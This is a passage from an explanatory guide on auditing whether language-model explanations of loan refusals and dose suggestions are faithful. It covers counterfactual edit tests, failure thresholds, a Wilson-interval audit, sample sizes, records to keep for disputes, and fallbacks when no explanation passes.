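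| Check that exposes it | Delete dark and pale words and compare the effects | Test the facts it doesn't mention; have someone who knows the field read the edited case | Change each fact it names, then each fact it omits |

All three checks work by changing the input and running the model again. A bank that can afford only one tool should therefore build one that edits applications, reruns the model on them and counts its answers.

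### Starting from the sentence the reader will see

It helps to write the explanation's main sentence before choosing a method, because the sentence determines what needs testing.

| Sentence | What would support it |
|---|---|
| "We would have approved this application with debt payments at 39% of income." | Repeated runs with only that figure changed |
| "Your recent job change was one of the main reasons." | A test of the job note, and tests of the other facts to see how many matter more |
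| "The guideline recommends a lower dose at this level of kidney function." | The guideline and the patient's results, with no test of the model |
| "The model applied a debt limit of 40%." | None of the three methods; runs on either side of 40% could at most show that the model behaves as if it had a limit |

The bank then has to define failure precisely enough for two people to agree on whether an explanation fails. For refusal letters, the rule might be that an explanation fails if deleting a fact it names lowers the probability of "decline" by less than 0.05, or if deleting a fact it omits has a larger effect than deleting one it names. Under this rule, a letter about the invented applicant that cites only debt payments and missed payments fails, because deleting the job note has a larger effect than deleting either.

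The test cases should be a random sample of the decisions that the bank will have to explain, including decisions that turned out to be wrong, and should exclude any case used while writing the prompt or choosing the edits. Teofili and colleagues found that Claude's own scores were much less faithful on its wrong answers than on its right ones. Adding worked examples to the prompt removed most of this gap, and the other two models showed almost no gap.

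The bank should also set the highest acceptable failure rate before it sees any results. A developer looking for bugs can tolerate a high rate, but letters to applicants need a much lower one because each failure may give somebody the wrong reason for a refusal.

### A small audit

Suppose the bank sets a limit of 5% and checks 200 explanations, of which 14 fail. The observed rate is 7%, but another 200 would give a somewhat different figure. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range for the underlying rate:

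[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of explanations, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.07 and n = 200, the interval runs from 4.2% to 11.4%.

The 5% limit lies inside that range, so the audit hasn't shown whether the explanations meet it. The bank is claiming that they do, so it shouldn't send the letters based on this result. With 200 explanations, the top of the range would be below 5% only if three or fewer failed.

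A larger audit allows a smaller margin. If L is the limit, the number of explanations needed is about

n = z²L(1 − L) / (L − p)²

For a limit of 5%, this means checking about 460 explanations if 3% of them fail, and about 1,800 if 4% do. Improving the explanations may well take less work than checking that many.

Failures can also be concentrated in one type of application, which the total doesn't show. Suppose 40 of the 200 applications contain a free-text note, and ten of the 14 failures are among them. The failure rate for applications with notes is 25%, far over the limit, with an interval from 14% to 40%. The other 160 have four failures, or 2.5%, but their interval still reaches 6.3%. The bank could reasonably plan to use the explanations only for applications without notes, but it would need a new sample to confirm that plan, because it based the plan on this one.

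The test is sometimes wrong too, especially when the bank estimates probabilities from repeated runs. If it wrongly fails 2% of good explanations, about four of the 14 failures are false alarms. If the bank reruns the failures and strikes out any that pass the second time, but doesn't also rerun some of the passes, it removes errors in one direction only and makes the rate look better than it is.

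The bank has to run the audit again after any change to the model or the prompt. A new sentence in the instructions can change decisions unrelated to it, and a provider may update a model without changing its name. Running a fixed set of perhaps 50 applications every week would give some warning of such a change. The formal audit should use new applications rather than that set or the original 200, because a prompt adjusted until it passes the same cases may still fail on others.

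### Confirming a rationale fact by fact

The most practical combination is a generated rationale that the bank checks with counterfactual tests before anyone reads it. The model is good at producing reasons in plain language, and the tests can establish which of those reasons the decision depended on.

Suppose the model's rationale for the invented applicant cites debt payments and missed payments. Both reasons pass, since the bank already knows that lower debt payments or a clean payment record would change the answer. If the bank stopped here, its letter would omit the job note, even though every reason it gave was true.

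To catch omissions, the bank also deletes the facts that the rationale doesn't mention, one at a time. If the application contains 20 facts, this adds 18 runs with token probabilities, and the job note stands out with an effect of 0.24. The bank then tests reworded versions of the note before adding it to the reasons. It should also delete related facts together, in case they duplicate each other.

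Producing the final letter from a fixed template is safer than having the model rewrite its rationale, because the rewrite could bring back a reason that failed testing. If the bank has access to an attention map, it can use the map to choose which facts to test first, but shouldn't use it to justify skipping any.

A hospital can do the same with a suggested dose. The doctor still checks the cited evidence. The hospital takes a sample of past cases, alters the kidney result and the findings linked to it together, and tests whether the suggested dose changes. Few wards could run that test while a patient waits, so it belongs in the audit.

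### What to keep for a later dispute

An applicant may complain a year or more after the decision, when the bank has changed its prompt and the provider has withdrawn the model. Nobody can rerun the case then, so the evidence must already be on record.

| Item | What to keep |
|---|---|
| Input | The full prompt as the model received it, with instructions, fetched documents and any values that software converted or filled in |
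| Model | The exact version and the date; for an open-weight model, a checksum that identifies the file of weights |
| Settings | Temperature, length limit, random seed if there was one, and whether the model reasoned before answering |
| Output | The unedited answer, any token probabilities, and any reasoning text, with summaries labelled as summaries |
| Explanation | The unedited text or scores, and the method and prompt that produced them |
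| Test results | Every edit, the number of runs and the answers, including tests that the explanation failed |
| Wording shown | The final text, who received it and when, and who edited it or overruled the model |

Suppose the invented applicant complains that they never missed a payment. The saved input shows that the model was given a record of two missed payments, and the saved test shows that approval would have been more likely than refusal without them. The bank can therefore tell that the disputed entry mattered, and it should reconsider the application if the entry was wrong. Without the saved test result, the bank could only test its current model, even though an earlier one produced the refusal.

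The bank should record failed tests, which are easy to leave out but among the most useful records for a validator. If the bank tried 40 edits and only one changed the answer, recording only that one makes the decision look much simpler than it was. The bank should also keep the model's draft with the final letter, because a dispute may depend on a reason that somebody added or removed between the two. These records contain sensitive personal information, so the bank needs to limit who can read them and delete them once no dispute can arise.

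### When no explanation passes

Sometimes the tests show that the bank has no explanation it can honestly send. The model may decline the same application in 52 runs out of 100, so the refusal was largely due to chance. Or 20 facts may each have a tiny effect, so that no short list of reasons stands out. In other cases the explanation passes the tests but shows a problem with the decision. If the applicant's spelling caused the refusal, a faithful letter would have to say so, and the decision needs to change.

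The bank can switch to a simpler model. In the LendingClub comparison, LightGBM predicted repayment better than the three language models, so switching may not make predictions worse for applications that contain only figures. A language model can still help with free text by extracting facts, for example that the applicant started a new job in March. A clerk checks the date against the note, and the scoring model uses only the date. The rest of the note's information is lost, though losing some of it, such as the applicant's spelling, may be an advantage.

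The language model could also be used for fewer tasks. The bank could let it approve applications and send all the others to a loan officer, so that the model never refuses anyone. The officers would soon realise that they were only seeing applications the model hadn't approved, and some would refuse them for that reason. Mixing in some unmarked applications that the model would have approved makes it harder to guess which ones it hadn't. Similarly, a hospital could restrict a model to the kinds of suggestion that passed the audit, if the software can reliably recognise them.

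If neither option works, a person can decide from the evidence without seeing the model's answer. The loan officer gets the application and the bank's policy, and the doctor gets the kidney result, the drug list and the guideline. The model can help find the relevant pages, but it may miss one, so the officer or doctor also needs the whole file. This takes longer, and people also give incomplete accounts of their decisions. But someone else can check the documents they used, and the reasons in the letter will at least come from whoever made the decision.
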